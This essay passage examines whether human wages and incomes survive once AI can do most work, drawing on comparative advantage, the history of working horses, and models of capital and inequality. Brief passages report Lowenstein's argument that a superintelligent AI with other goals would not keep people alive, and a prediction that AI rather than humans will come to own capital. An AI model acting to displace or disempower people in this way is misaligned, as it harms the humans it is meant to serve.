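| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

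Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hotdogs. Both countries gain if a hotdog sells for anything between 1.5 and 2.25 buns. Yudkowsky sets the price at two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 more hotdogs. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. After the trade, each country has 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, the same as before, for less work.

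### What the example assumes

The example depends on several assumptions:

- Both countries' workers go on existing, however little their work is worth.
- Neither country can quickly add workers.
- Each country keeps its property and is free to refuse a trade, so neither can simply seize what it wants.
- Trading itself costs almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the table counts hours of work but not what it takes to keep a worker alive. Suppose the land that feeds a Sylvanian could feed a Freedonian instead. The 45 hotdogs that take Sylvanians 45 hours would take Freedonians 27, so a landowner could get the same hotdogs while feeding 40 percent fewer workers. Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but the landowner does better still by replacing the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky writes that, in the same way, it isn't always profitable to give horses enough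 hay to live on.

Textbooks can treat the number of workers as fixed because countries can't quickly replace each other's workers, but this assumption doesn't hold for AI. A comment under the essay *What about the horses?* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

### Why trade sets no living wage

Suppose an hour of AI work yields either 100 units of research or 50 meals, and an hour of human work yields either 1 unit of research or 2 meals. AI gives up two units of research for each meal it makes, while a person gives up only half a unit, so the person has the comparative advantage in meals. If an AI-hour costs $10, AI can make a meal for 20 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same meal, so the person can earn at most 40 cents an hour. If an AI-hour costs $1,000, a meal costs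 $20 and the person can earn at most $40 an hour.

In both cases, the wage can't exceed 4 percent of the price of an AI-hour. It also can't fall below 1 percent, because the person could do research instead. Comparative advantage keeps the wage within this range, but it doesn't determine the price of an AI-hour, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on the wage. Barnett makes this point against economists who cite the principle as reassurance. He argues that a job can always exist if someone will do it for little enough, and that the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy food.

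A wage of 40 cents an hour may be too low to live on even if a meal costs only 20 cents to prepare. The ingredients take land, water and energy, and the worker also needs somewhere to live. Suppose ingredients and rent come to $20 a day. The table shows how many hours a person would have to work to cover one day's expenses.

| | Price of an AI-hour | Highest human wage | Ingredients and rent per day | Hours of work needed |
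|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is cheap | $10 | $0.40 | $20 | 50 |
| Computer chips are scarce | $1,000 | $40 | $20 | 0.5 |
| Energy and land are scarce | $1,000 | $40 | $2,000 | 50 |

When AI is expensive, people can earn higher wages. This helps them if the expense comes from something they don't need, such as chips, but it may not help at all if it comes from energy and land, which they also need.

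Trading costs could also eliminate the wage. In a June 2026 interview on the economics of AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies may organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people, so that including a person would cause delays and mistakes. In the meal example, a human hour is worth at most 4 percent of an AI-hour, or 2.4 minutes of AI time. If AI spends longer than that on instructing the person and checking the work for each human hour, hiring the person loses money even at a wage of zero, whatever an AI-hour costs.

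### Noah Smith's case for scarce computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. His reason is that AI needs computing power and people don't. However much computing power the world has, the amount is limited at any moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

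In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would give up $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, who has nothing nearly as valuable to do instead.

In the same example, the human doctor would lose the job if computing power became cheap enough. If the patient needs only one appointment, the AI's is worth $800 more than the human's. Once the computing power for it costs less than $800, the patient is better off paying for the AI, even if the human works for nothing.

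Readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap computing would get. He replied that his argument would hold however abundant it became, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for it, so the opportunity cost of using AI for minor jobs keeps rising.

Some recent evidence supports him. Patel points out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better and the world has far more computing power. Smarter models have made an hour on the chip more valuable. Computing power is also scarce compared with human labour. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people on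 a 40-hour week, which is much less than the human workforce provides. With efficient open models, however, the same memory could run billions of agents.

But people compete with the work that AI does, and the price of that work is falling much faster than the price of chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of an AI-hour in the meal example fell from $1,000 at that rate, the human wage ceiling would drop from $40 to about $3 in a year and 24 cents in two. Smith is right that AI always has an opportunity cost, but the cost of replacing a particular worker can still fall.

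An article on Econlib (2026) suggests that the price of computing may soon fall more slowly, because the spacing between the switches on a chip is only about 140 times the width of a carbon atom. This limits how much more tightly engineers can pack the switches, but they can still build more chips and write more efficient software.

Smith acknowledges the danger in the table's last row, where AI's owners bid up the price of energy. He gives two precedents. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing crops for sale is also thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

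He is optimistic for two reasons. Chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing power. He also thinks most governments would step in before people starved. When he republished the essay in 2026, he wrote that it could be read as a case for limiting data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. Comparative advantage alone therefore can't support his optimistic forecast, which also depends partly on politics.

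### Whether AI replaces people or works beside them

Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence starts with a shortage of capital, such as factories and roads. He uses a standard formula, Y = AL^aK^b, where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b measure how much labour and capital matter. If AI can do all human work, every new AI worker adds to L. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, or aAL^(a−1)K^b.

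If a is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in labour with no new capital cuts wages by 84 percent. If capital also grows tenfold and b is 0.4, wages fall by 60 percent. Barnett thinks AI could well multiply faster than other capital, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would be a huge project. AI could also speed up construction, which would offset some of the fall in wages.

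He also argues that low wages would not correct themselves. In an economy of people alone, starvation would eventually make workers scarce and raise wages again, but AI that needs less energy than people would replace the workers who died.

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) objects that Barnett's formula treats people and AI as perfect substitutes. Tabarrok calls them perfect substitutes if one AI can replace the same number of people in every job. If AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute. More AI then makes each person more productive, because a person who takes over some economics work frees AI to write software.

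Tabarrok points out that even people with and without university degrees are imperfect substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 for these two groups. A simple formula with an elasticity of exactly 2 shows how much the difference could matter:

Y = (√L + √M)²

- Y is output.
- L is the amount of human labour.
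- M is the amount of AI labour.

If L and M are both 1, output is 4 and people earn 2, half of it. If M rises to 100, output is 121 and people earn 11, more than five times as much as before, although their share of output falls to 9 percent. If AI could replace people no more easily than workers with degrees can replace workers without them, more AI would make people richer indefinitely.

Tabarrok doesn't think substitution settles the matter, because AI might make the goods people produce so plentiful that their prices fall faster than human productivity rises. He relies on two further forces to keep wages up: people can use new technology and equipment, which horses couldn't, and the humans who own AI will spend much of their new income on things other humans make. He would worry about robots of roughly human intelligence that replaced many workers without adding much to technology or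 income. Another danger would be a new AI product that people couldn't make and that absorbed most of everyone's spending, such as status goods in a virtual world.

The meal example shows that imperfect substitution can still leave wages very low. AI is 100 times as good as a person at research but only 25 times as good at meals, so the two are imperfect substitutes. If AI were 100 times as good at both, the person could earn at most 1 percent of the price of an AI-hour for each hour of work. The person's smaller disadvantage at meals raises that ceiling to 4 percent, or 40 cents an hour when an AI-hour costs $10.

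A comment under Tabarrok's essay similarly argues that the human body's need for 100 watts works like a minimum wage. Suppose an AI runs on 10 watts and is 1,000 times as good as the best programmers but only twice as good as the best economists. If people can keep building such AIs until each one earns only enough to pay for its energy, a human economist earns enough to buy 5 watts, a twentieth of what the body needs.

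Substitutes can also improve. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses too, but engines gradually took over almost all of horses' work. An elasticity measured between two groups of people is therefore a poor guide to how easily a technology that keeps improving can replace people. Tabarrok's argument is strongest for the period when AI is much better than people at some work and only slightly better, or worse, at the rest.

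### The computing cost of a person's work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens once computing power grows without limit and AI can do every kind of work given enough of it. He divides work into two kinds. For the economy to keep growing, it needs more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but not more "supplementary" work, which might include hospitality, design or the arts.

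In Restrepo's model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Human labour doesn't grow, so any bottleneck work left to people alone would hold back everything else. Restrepo adds that Ricardo never required both sides to specialise, so comparative advantage doesn't imply that AI should leave some of this work entirely to people. A very large country can produce both goods, and its costs then set their prices. In the meal example, people earn the full 40 cents an hour only if AI makes some of the meals too.

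If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

- Q is the economy's total computing power.
- H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people do.
- A is the output from each unit of computing power.

A person's wage is A times the computing power needed to reproduce their work. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

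Suppose each unit of computing power produces $1 and human work is worth 100 units. When computers supply another 100 units, the economy produces $200 and people earn half. When computers supply 9,900 units, the economy produces $10,000 and people still earn $100, which is now 1 percent. Wages stop growing with the economy, but they don't collapse. Restrepo gives a rough guide to how small the human share could get, citing estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. The brains of eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

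Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A small group of workers could leave the AI economy and produce what they did before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. The theorem covers workers as a whole, though, and some could still lose a great deal, particularly if AI suddenly becomes able to do work that had paid them a premium.

The same reasoning makes the 13-fold yearly fall in price less worrying. If better software halves the computing power needed for every task, reproducing a person's work takes half as much computing power, but each unit of computing power also produces twice as much, so the wage buys as many AI-made goods as before.

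Restrepo's guarantee fails if production also needs land, energy or anything else that is limited. Workers who left the AI economy would need some of these resources, and would have to outbid AI for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply, which would limit how far wages could fall. Barnett thinks shortages will eventually outweigh that expansion. Wages are set by the market in the same way in both models, which differ mainly on whether the supply of these resources can keep up with demand.

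### Goods that people want from people

People may also keep work that customers want a human to do. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and gives the example of a concert whose audience wants human performers even if robots could play just as well. AI could not compete for this work by getting better or cheaper, so the work would be a human niche in the market.

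In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) thinks the niche could be large. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, and estimates that such work already employs nearly 50 million Americans. His main argument is that people change what they buy as they get richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because when food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things. Households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects everyone to spend more of their money on services like these.

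Imas and his colleagues also tested whether people pay more for human work. They asked people to bid for art prints that were either unique or one of many copies. Uniqueness raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but an AI-made print by only 21 percent. The experiment suggests that AI makes art seem less exclusive, although it doesn't show that people would pay extra for a human nurse or waiter. Imas also cites Starbucks, which cut back on automation and hired more baristas after concluding that customers valued hospitality.

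A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School suggests that the protected niche may be smaller. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that they asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation in about 30 percent of occupations today, and in 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than people. Harvard's D3, a research institute, reports that only a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, met resistance that better AI didn't reduce. The survey's abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives 23,570 ratings in all, only about 25 per occupation. People may also feel differently once they have to pay more for a human.

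Trammell doubts that rising incomes will favour human services in the long run. In a comment under Imas's essay, he points out that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep giving us new things to buy. In the interview with Patel, he imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts and yoghurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

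Imas replies that performers are too narrow a category and that he isn't predicting labour will keep its share of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold and only 2 percent of it went to human workers, their total income would still be more than three times what it is now, when labour gets about 60 percent. Whether they could live well on it would again depend on the price of land and energy.

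The customers for this work would have to be people, since AI has no obvious reason to want a human barista. People can't sustain the niche just by buying from each other, because they spend some of the money they earn on machine-made goods. Suppose people receive R from property or public support, earn W from each other, and spend a fraction h of their total income on human work. Then W = h(R + W), or W = hR/(1 − h). If R is 100 and people spend 20 percent of their income on human work, they earn 25 from it; if they spend half, they earn 100. If R is zero, they earn nothing, however much they prefer human service.

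Who receives that outside income also matters. If a few people own nearly everything, everyone else depends on what those few choose to buy. Patel points out that the very rich reinvest most of their wealth, and Trammell argues that whoever never tires of accumulating capital will eventually own most of it. Imas answers that if the return on investment falls, the rich will have less reason to save and will spend more. His forecast is mainly for rich countries, and he is more worried about poorer ones that export ordinary goods.

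### Trading partners can still be competitors

Competitive exclusion is about survival on a shared resource, while comparative advantage is about gains from exchange, so both can hold at once.

Suppose a person can earn $30 a day without dealing with AI and $40 by trading with it, while food and rent cost $25 a day. The AI economy then expands and pushes the cost of food and rent to $60. The person still gains $10 a day from trade but is now $20 short of the cost of food and rent. The loss came from having to buy food and land in the same market as AI, not from the trade.

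People who sell human-made services have the same problem. A therapist whose clients insist on a human doesn't compete with AI for those clients, but still needs a home, heating and food. If the clients are AI's owners, their growing wealth could raise the therapist's fees, but AI's growing demand for land could also raise the rent. The therapist's niche would be safe only if fees kept up with the cost of living.

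## What happened to working horses

Horses are the closest precedent for workers who can't earn a living because machines do their work for less. The number of horses depended on the value of their work, and for most of the nineteenth century new technology made that work more valuable. Then engines began to do it for less than the cost of keeping a horse.

The US Department of Agriculture's figures for horses and mules on farms, from USDA's *Horses and Mules* and USDA's *Equine 2015* (2017), show the rise and fall:

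| Year | Millions on farms |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1910 | 24.0 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 3.0 |
| 1978 | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 4.3 |
| 2012 | 3.9 |

The peak came between censuses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put it at 26.7 million in 1918. The number of horses in cities and mines declined sooner and faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

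The low point is harder to date, because farm censuses miss many riding horses. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) places it in the 1950s and describes a steady recovery afterward, as people took up riding for pleasure. Surveys from 2001 to 2003 gave totals from 3.75 million, counting only horses on farms, to 9.2 million. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* reports an industry estimate of 6.7 million for 2023, about a quarter of the peak.

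### From railways to tractors

The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, despite the railways. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a coach owner who foresaw "annihilation" in 1831, and coaches did nearly disappear between Liverpool and Manchester, falling from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But trains carried far more people and goods than coaches had, and getting them all to and from the station created more work for horses.

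Horses were still becoming more numerous and more expensive in the early 1910s, even though cars and lorries were already in use. *More Horses*, an American newspaper item from the time, called this "almost unbelievable".

Engines took over farm work one task at a time. According to Olmstead and Rhode, early petrol tractors could plough but were too big to weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could weed between rows and also power the machinery it towed. Rubber tyres, which arrived on new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, but within a few years most farms no longer needed them. Tractors supplied 11 percent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by 1954 tractors outnumbered horses and mules,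 4.69 million to 4.1 million.

Falling prices slowed the switch to tractors. After inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, and hay became cheaper too, so a farmer could save money by keeping horses a little longer. Horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925 even in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, where only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, because northern farms and cities were selling off their animals. Machines could likewise lower wages in towns where nobody has bought one.

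Cheap hay didn't keep horses in work, partly because feed was only one of their costs. In 1944 American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules, or about 60 hours per animal. Farmers also had to feed horses on days when they did no work, whereas an idle tractor used no fuel.

Farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. They used most of the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and gave most of the horses' pasture to cattle.

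### How the horses disappeared

The number of working horses fell mostly because breeders stopped producing replacements. Yudkowsky, like many others who compare humans to horses, instead describes the horses as going to glue factories.

Olmstead and Rhode explain the decline in horse breeding with a ratio they call "Dobbin's q", the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. If raising a horse costs $100 and it sells for $80, breeding loses money. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, the number of registered breeding males in six important states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier.

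In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to keep numbers steady. This shortfall of 650,000 a year was close to the decline of just over 600,000 a year between the censuses of 1925 and 1930. The shortfall in births can therefore account for the decline in those years without any unusual amount of killing. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

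Slaughter became important later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) compares the number of animals killed in federally inspected plants with the yearly fall in the population. The number killed was equal to 6 percent of the fall in 1940, but between 36 and 49 percent in every year from 1950 to 1958. Over the whole period, the plants killed about 3.4 million animals while the population fell by 11.4 million. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Deaths exceeded the fall in population because foals replaced some of the animals that died, so slaughter's share of all deaths was probably lower than these percentages, although Csorba's figures leave out uninspected plants.

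Many farmers kept old horses out of affection after buying a tractor. This spared those animals but did little to increase the size of the next generation. It also made the total number of horses a late sign of falling demand. In 1930 farms still had 18.9 million horses and mules, but most spending on new farm power had been going to tractors for several years.

### Who has compared people to horses

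Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made the comparison between workers and horses famous. *Learning (more)* traces it to 1966, when he used the horse's recent decline to show what technology might do to workers. His warning seemed right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent, but unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed far below that level. Many economists now regard the comparison as another failed prediction.

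The record of false alarms about machines replacing human workers is less reassuring than it seems, because horses had one just as good. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that people had wrongly expected canals, railways and even bicycles to replace horses. In 1910 an optimist could have cited decades of such false alarms. Then engines became able to do nearly everything a horse could do, so a growing economy no longer needed more horses. We can't tell from past false alarms whether AI will become able to do nearly everything human workers can.

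The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed" (quoted on Greenspun's blog). *Learning (more)* gives an example. In a day, a horse can plough one acre, and a tractor can either plough five acres or haul 50 tons for a mile. Each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 tons for a mile. If the extra hauling earns less than the horse's daily keep, the farmer is better off without the horse, even though ploughing is its comparative advantage.

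Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee were more hopeful in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They stressed that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote, and that people often want to deal with other people.

Lowenstein argues that neither trade nor competition between superintelligent AIs would protect humans, because keeping people alive would use resources that an AI with other goals could better use elsewhere. People were fond of horses, he says, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. He wants to slow AI development dramatically or halt it.

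The history of the tractor supports his point about competition. Competition among farmers made things worse for horses, because a farmer who kept a full team out of loyalty had higher costs than a neighbour who didn't. Competition would help people only if the rivals needed something people could withhold.

Andy Jones's *Horses*, a short talk he published in December 2025, focuses more on speed. He says that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and then 90 percent of America's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. But census figures show a fall of 60 percent in those years. A fall of more than 90 percent took from 1920 until the 1960s, though the number of horses in cities fell by almost that much in 15 years.

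Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, also writes that in 2024 he and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after the company's AI model Claude became good enough to help, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Demand for answers had grown about as dramatically as demand for transport did after the railways, but this time the machine did the extra work too. This example covers one task at one AI company, and Jones does not say that anyone lost a job.

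### How people differ from horses

| Difference | Does it protect wages? | Does it protect income or survival in other ways? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can learn new trades and use new tools | Yes | No | AI that learns new work as fast and needs no human operator |
| People can bargain | Yes, while employers need them | Only if they have something besides work to withhold | Cheap replacements |
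| People are the customers | Yes, where customers want a human | No | Loss of the income they spend |
| People can own property | No | Yes | Sale or seizure |
| People can vote | Only if the law reserves jobs for them | Yes | Governments that no longer answer to voters |
| Nobody breeds people for profit | No | Yes | Living costs that discourage having children |

The tractor replaced both draft animals and farm workers, but the workers were better able to change trades. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had replaced about 23 million draft animals and the labour of 1.7 million people. Many people who left farming found other jobs. Horses had changed jobs before, from stagecoaches to station deliveries, but nearly all their jobs involved pulling or carrying, and engines came to do both.

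New tools may not be enough to keep wages up, however. In a comment under *Learning (more)*, its author offers a simple model in which investors can either equip people or buy machines that work alone:

Y = A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

- Y is output and L is the number of workers.
- K_h is the equipment that people use, and K_r is the stock of machines that work alone.
- A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is.
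- α measures how much labour matters when people use equipment. A traditional value is two thirds.

Investors put money into whichever method pays better, so as the machines improve, investors spend less on equipment for people. People's ability to use tools therefore protects their wages only if those tools keep improving fast enough. With α at two thirds, wages hold steady only if A_h grows a third as fast as A_r. If A_r grows by 10 percent a year and A_h by 1.5 percent, wages fall by nearly 3 percent a year and halve in about 25 years. If A_h grows by 4 percent instead, wages rise by about 1 percent a year.

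Bargaining power has a similar limit. A strike works when it costs the employer more than giving in would, and a machine that can do the strikers' jobs for less removes most of that cost. Even if horses had been able to strike, it would have made little difference by 1950, because machines could do their work for less.

Horses consumed a great deal without being customers. In the decades before 1920, horses and mules ate the produce of more than a quarter of America's harvested cropland, but they did so at their owners' expense. When the owners stopped paying, farmers grew something else. People choose what to buy with their own money, and they spend some of it on work that only another human can do. Racing and riding still give horses work that only a horse can do, but this niche depends on what their owners can afford. Farmer Mac, which finances farm loans, links a recent decline in horse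 keeping partly to the rising cost of feed, hoof care and vets.

A working horse ate the crops from about three acres, plus some pasture. If horses had owned that land and been able to defend their title to it, they could have lived off it even after tractors took over their work.

Votes can protect people who own nothing, but America's wild horses depend on laws in which they have no say. Congress passed a law protecting them in 1971. Kilby reports that in 2006 about 32,000 wild horses and burros lived on federal land, where officials set population limits and used birth control, and another 26,000 lived in holding facilities. Under the original rules, the government kept unadopted animals for life. To save money, Congress allowed their unrestricted sale in 2004.

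Low prices led breeders to produce fewer horses, but low wages would not stop human births in the same way, because nobody breeds people for profit. People whose work had lost its value would still be there and would need another source of income. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that birth rates could fall anyway if families couldn't afford the space for children. The human population would then shrink mostly through fewer births, as the horse population did at first, although parents would make the decision.

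## Whether owning capital and land would protect people

Property is the largest difference between humans and a species facing a stronger competitor, because no other species has anything like it. A working horse had no claim to food apart from its work, so it lost its food when that work lost its value. A landowner can be frail, idle and bad at farming and still collect rent because courts enforce the title, whereas a robin keeps its territory only while it can chase off other robins. People also own shares in companies, and they have a claim on public revenue through pensions and votes.

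Owning capital and land protects people only if AI and its owners respect property rights. Even if everyone obeys the law, property owners' share of wealth could still shrink, and many people own very little.

### Living on assets

The economist Robin Hanson compares people in a machine economy to retirees, who don't need to outwork the young because they live on what they own. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, software copies of human brains take over nearly all work, and the economy doubles roughly every month. People can no longer earn a living, but they start out owning most of the capital, and their investments grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson also warns that people with no assets, insurance or charity to fall back on could starve.

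The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar result in *Superintelligence* (2014) for what he calls a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, he assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall much as they do in Korinek's model, while all income goes to capital and its owners become very wealthy. People who own no capital may get a small fraction of others' wealth through charity or redistribution.

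Even modest savings could grow enough to live on. Suppose someone has $50,000 in investments that return 20 percent a year, which is $10,000 in the first year. If they spent a quarter of the return each year and reinvested the rest, they could spend $2,500 in the first year and about $41,000 a year two decades later, without working. This example illustrates Korinek's property condition from the owner's point of view.

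### People who own little

Many people don't have $50,000 in investments. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent hold no stocks. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that American households own, and the poorer half holds 1 percent.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

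Poorer people tend to hold the wrong mix of assets for this protection. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or generating power. Most of its price pays for the building and for being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A homeowner therefore has shelter but owns little of the land that might be useful to machines.

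Poor countries have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported machinery and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this faster growth to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. Selling natural resources would not make up for it, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

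Governments could give people capital before their wages disappear. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with limits on selling it early. Bostrom warns that if every newcomer gets a share of a common pool, the groups that reproduce fastest will claim more and more of it. Software makes this much worse. Suppose 1,000 people share a pool of $1 million equally, and the law also gives an equal share to every copy of a program that starts as one copy and doubles daily. Each person's share falls from $1,000 to less than $500 in ten days and to less than $1 in twenty. Bostrom's solution is for parents, including programs that copy themselves, to provide for their offspring from their own resources.

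Reserved land could protect people who own no shares, as in the "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. The land would have to stay off the market, because a family that sold its plot for a fortune might spend the money and leave its grandchildren with nothing. For a similar reason, Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend down their assets.

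### How owners can grow richer and still lose ground

Suppose people and AI-run holdings start with equal wealth, and all investments return 20 percent a year. The AI-run holdings reinvest everything, so they grow by 20 percent a year. People spend a quarter of their return and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 15 percent a year. The ratio of human to AI-run wealth is then multiplied by 1.15/1.20 each year, so it halves about every 16 years.

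People's wealth keeps doubling every five years, like the slower-growing balance in Hardin's bank example when the bank confiscates nothing. Their share of total wealth still shrinks, and whether that matters depends on what they want to buy.

Factories can make more shirts, so a rich buyer who orders a thousand doesn't stop anyone else from buying one. If the price of manufactured goods stays the same, people can buy more than 7,000 times as many of them after 64 years.

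Nobody can make more land. Suppose the yearly rent on all land equals 1 percent of total wealth, and people need to rent a quarter of the land for homes and food. At first their rent is 0.5 a year, a tenth of the 5 they spend.

| Years | Human wealth | AI-run wealth | Human share of total | Rent as a share of human spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 16 | 936 | 1,849 | 34% | 15% |
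| 32 | 8,757 | 34,182 | 20% | 25% |
| 64 | 767,000 | 11.7 million | 6% | 81% |

After about 69 years, rent would take everything people spend, although their wealth would have grown about 15,000-fold.

People who already own the land they need avoid this, because they pay no rent. A property tax based on market value could still force them to sell.

In the example, people steadily fall behind the AI-run holdings because they spend more as they get richer. They could also prevent this by keeping their spending at 5 a year, which would always leave them with at least three quarters as much as those holdings. But tenants couldn't do that if their rent kept rising.

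The example also assumes that rent keeps pace with total wealth from the start. Trammell and Patel think natural resources will presumably earn nearly all income if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, but that the share going to resources may stay low for a long time. That would give people time to buy land while it was still cheap.

### Why patient owners could end up with almost everything

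The same arithmetic applies among people. Suppose two families each earn a 20 percent annual return. If one spends 5 percent of its wealth each year and the other spends 1 percent, their wealth grows by 15 and 19 percent a year. Starting from equal fortunes, the second family is about 30 times as rich as the first after a century.

Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated tools, the return on each tool fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality. The rich could then keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns, and almost everything would eventually belong to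 the heirs of those who started rich, saved most and invested for long-term growth.

Owners who reinvest everything don't have to be AIs. They could be family trusts that stop heirs from spending the money, or charitable foundations. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would barely slow the growth of a foundation that earned 50 percent a year.

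Others expect inequality to stay as it is rather than grow. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which would keep today's fortunes in the same proportions. That conclusion holds only if people also save at the same rate. Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be equal, because small investors can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

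*Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One such assumption in the essay is that human heirs will still own the capital. In a comment under the essay, a researcher who helped develop the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that AI will own it instead, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero.

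### Whether taxes could keep up

A modest tax would stop the decline in the human share of wealth in the example. Suppose the government takes 1 percent of AI-run holdings each year and gives it to people, who reinvest it. When people own a fifth of all wealth, AI-run holdings are four times as large as theirs, so the tax adds 4 percentage points to the growth of human wealth. Human wealth and AI-run holdings then both grow by 19 percent a year, and the human share stays at a fifth.

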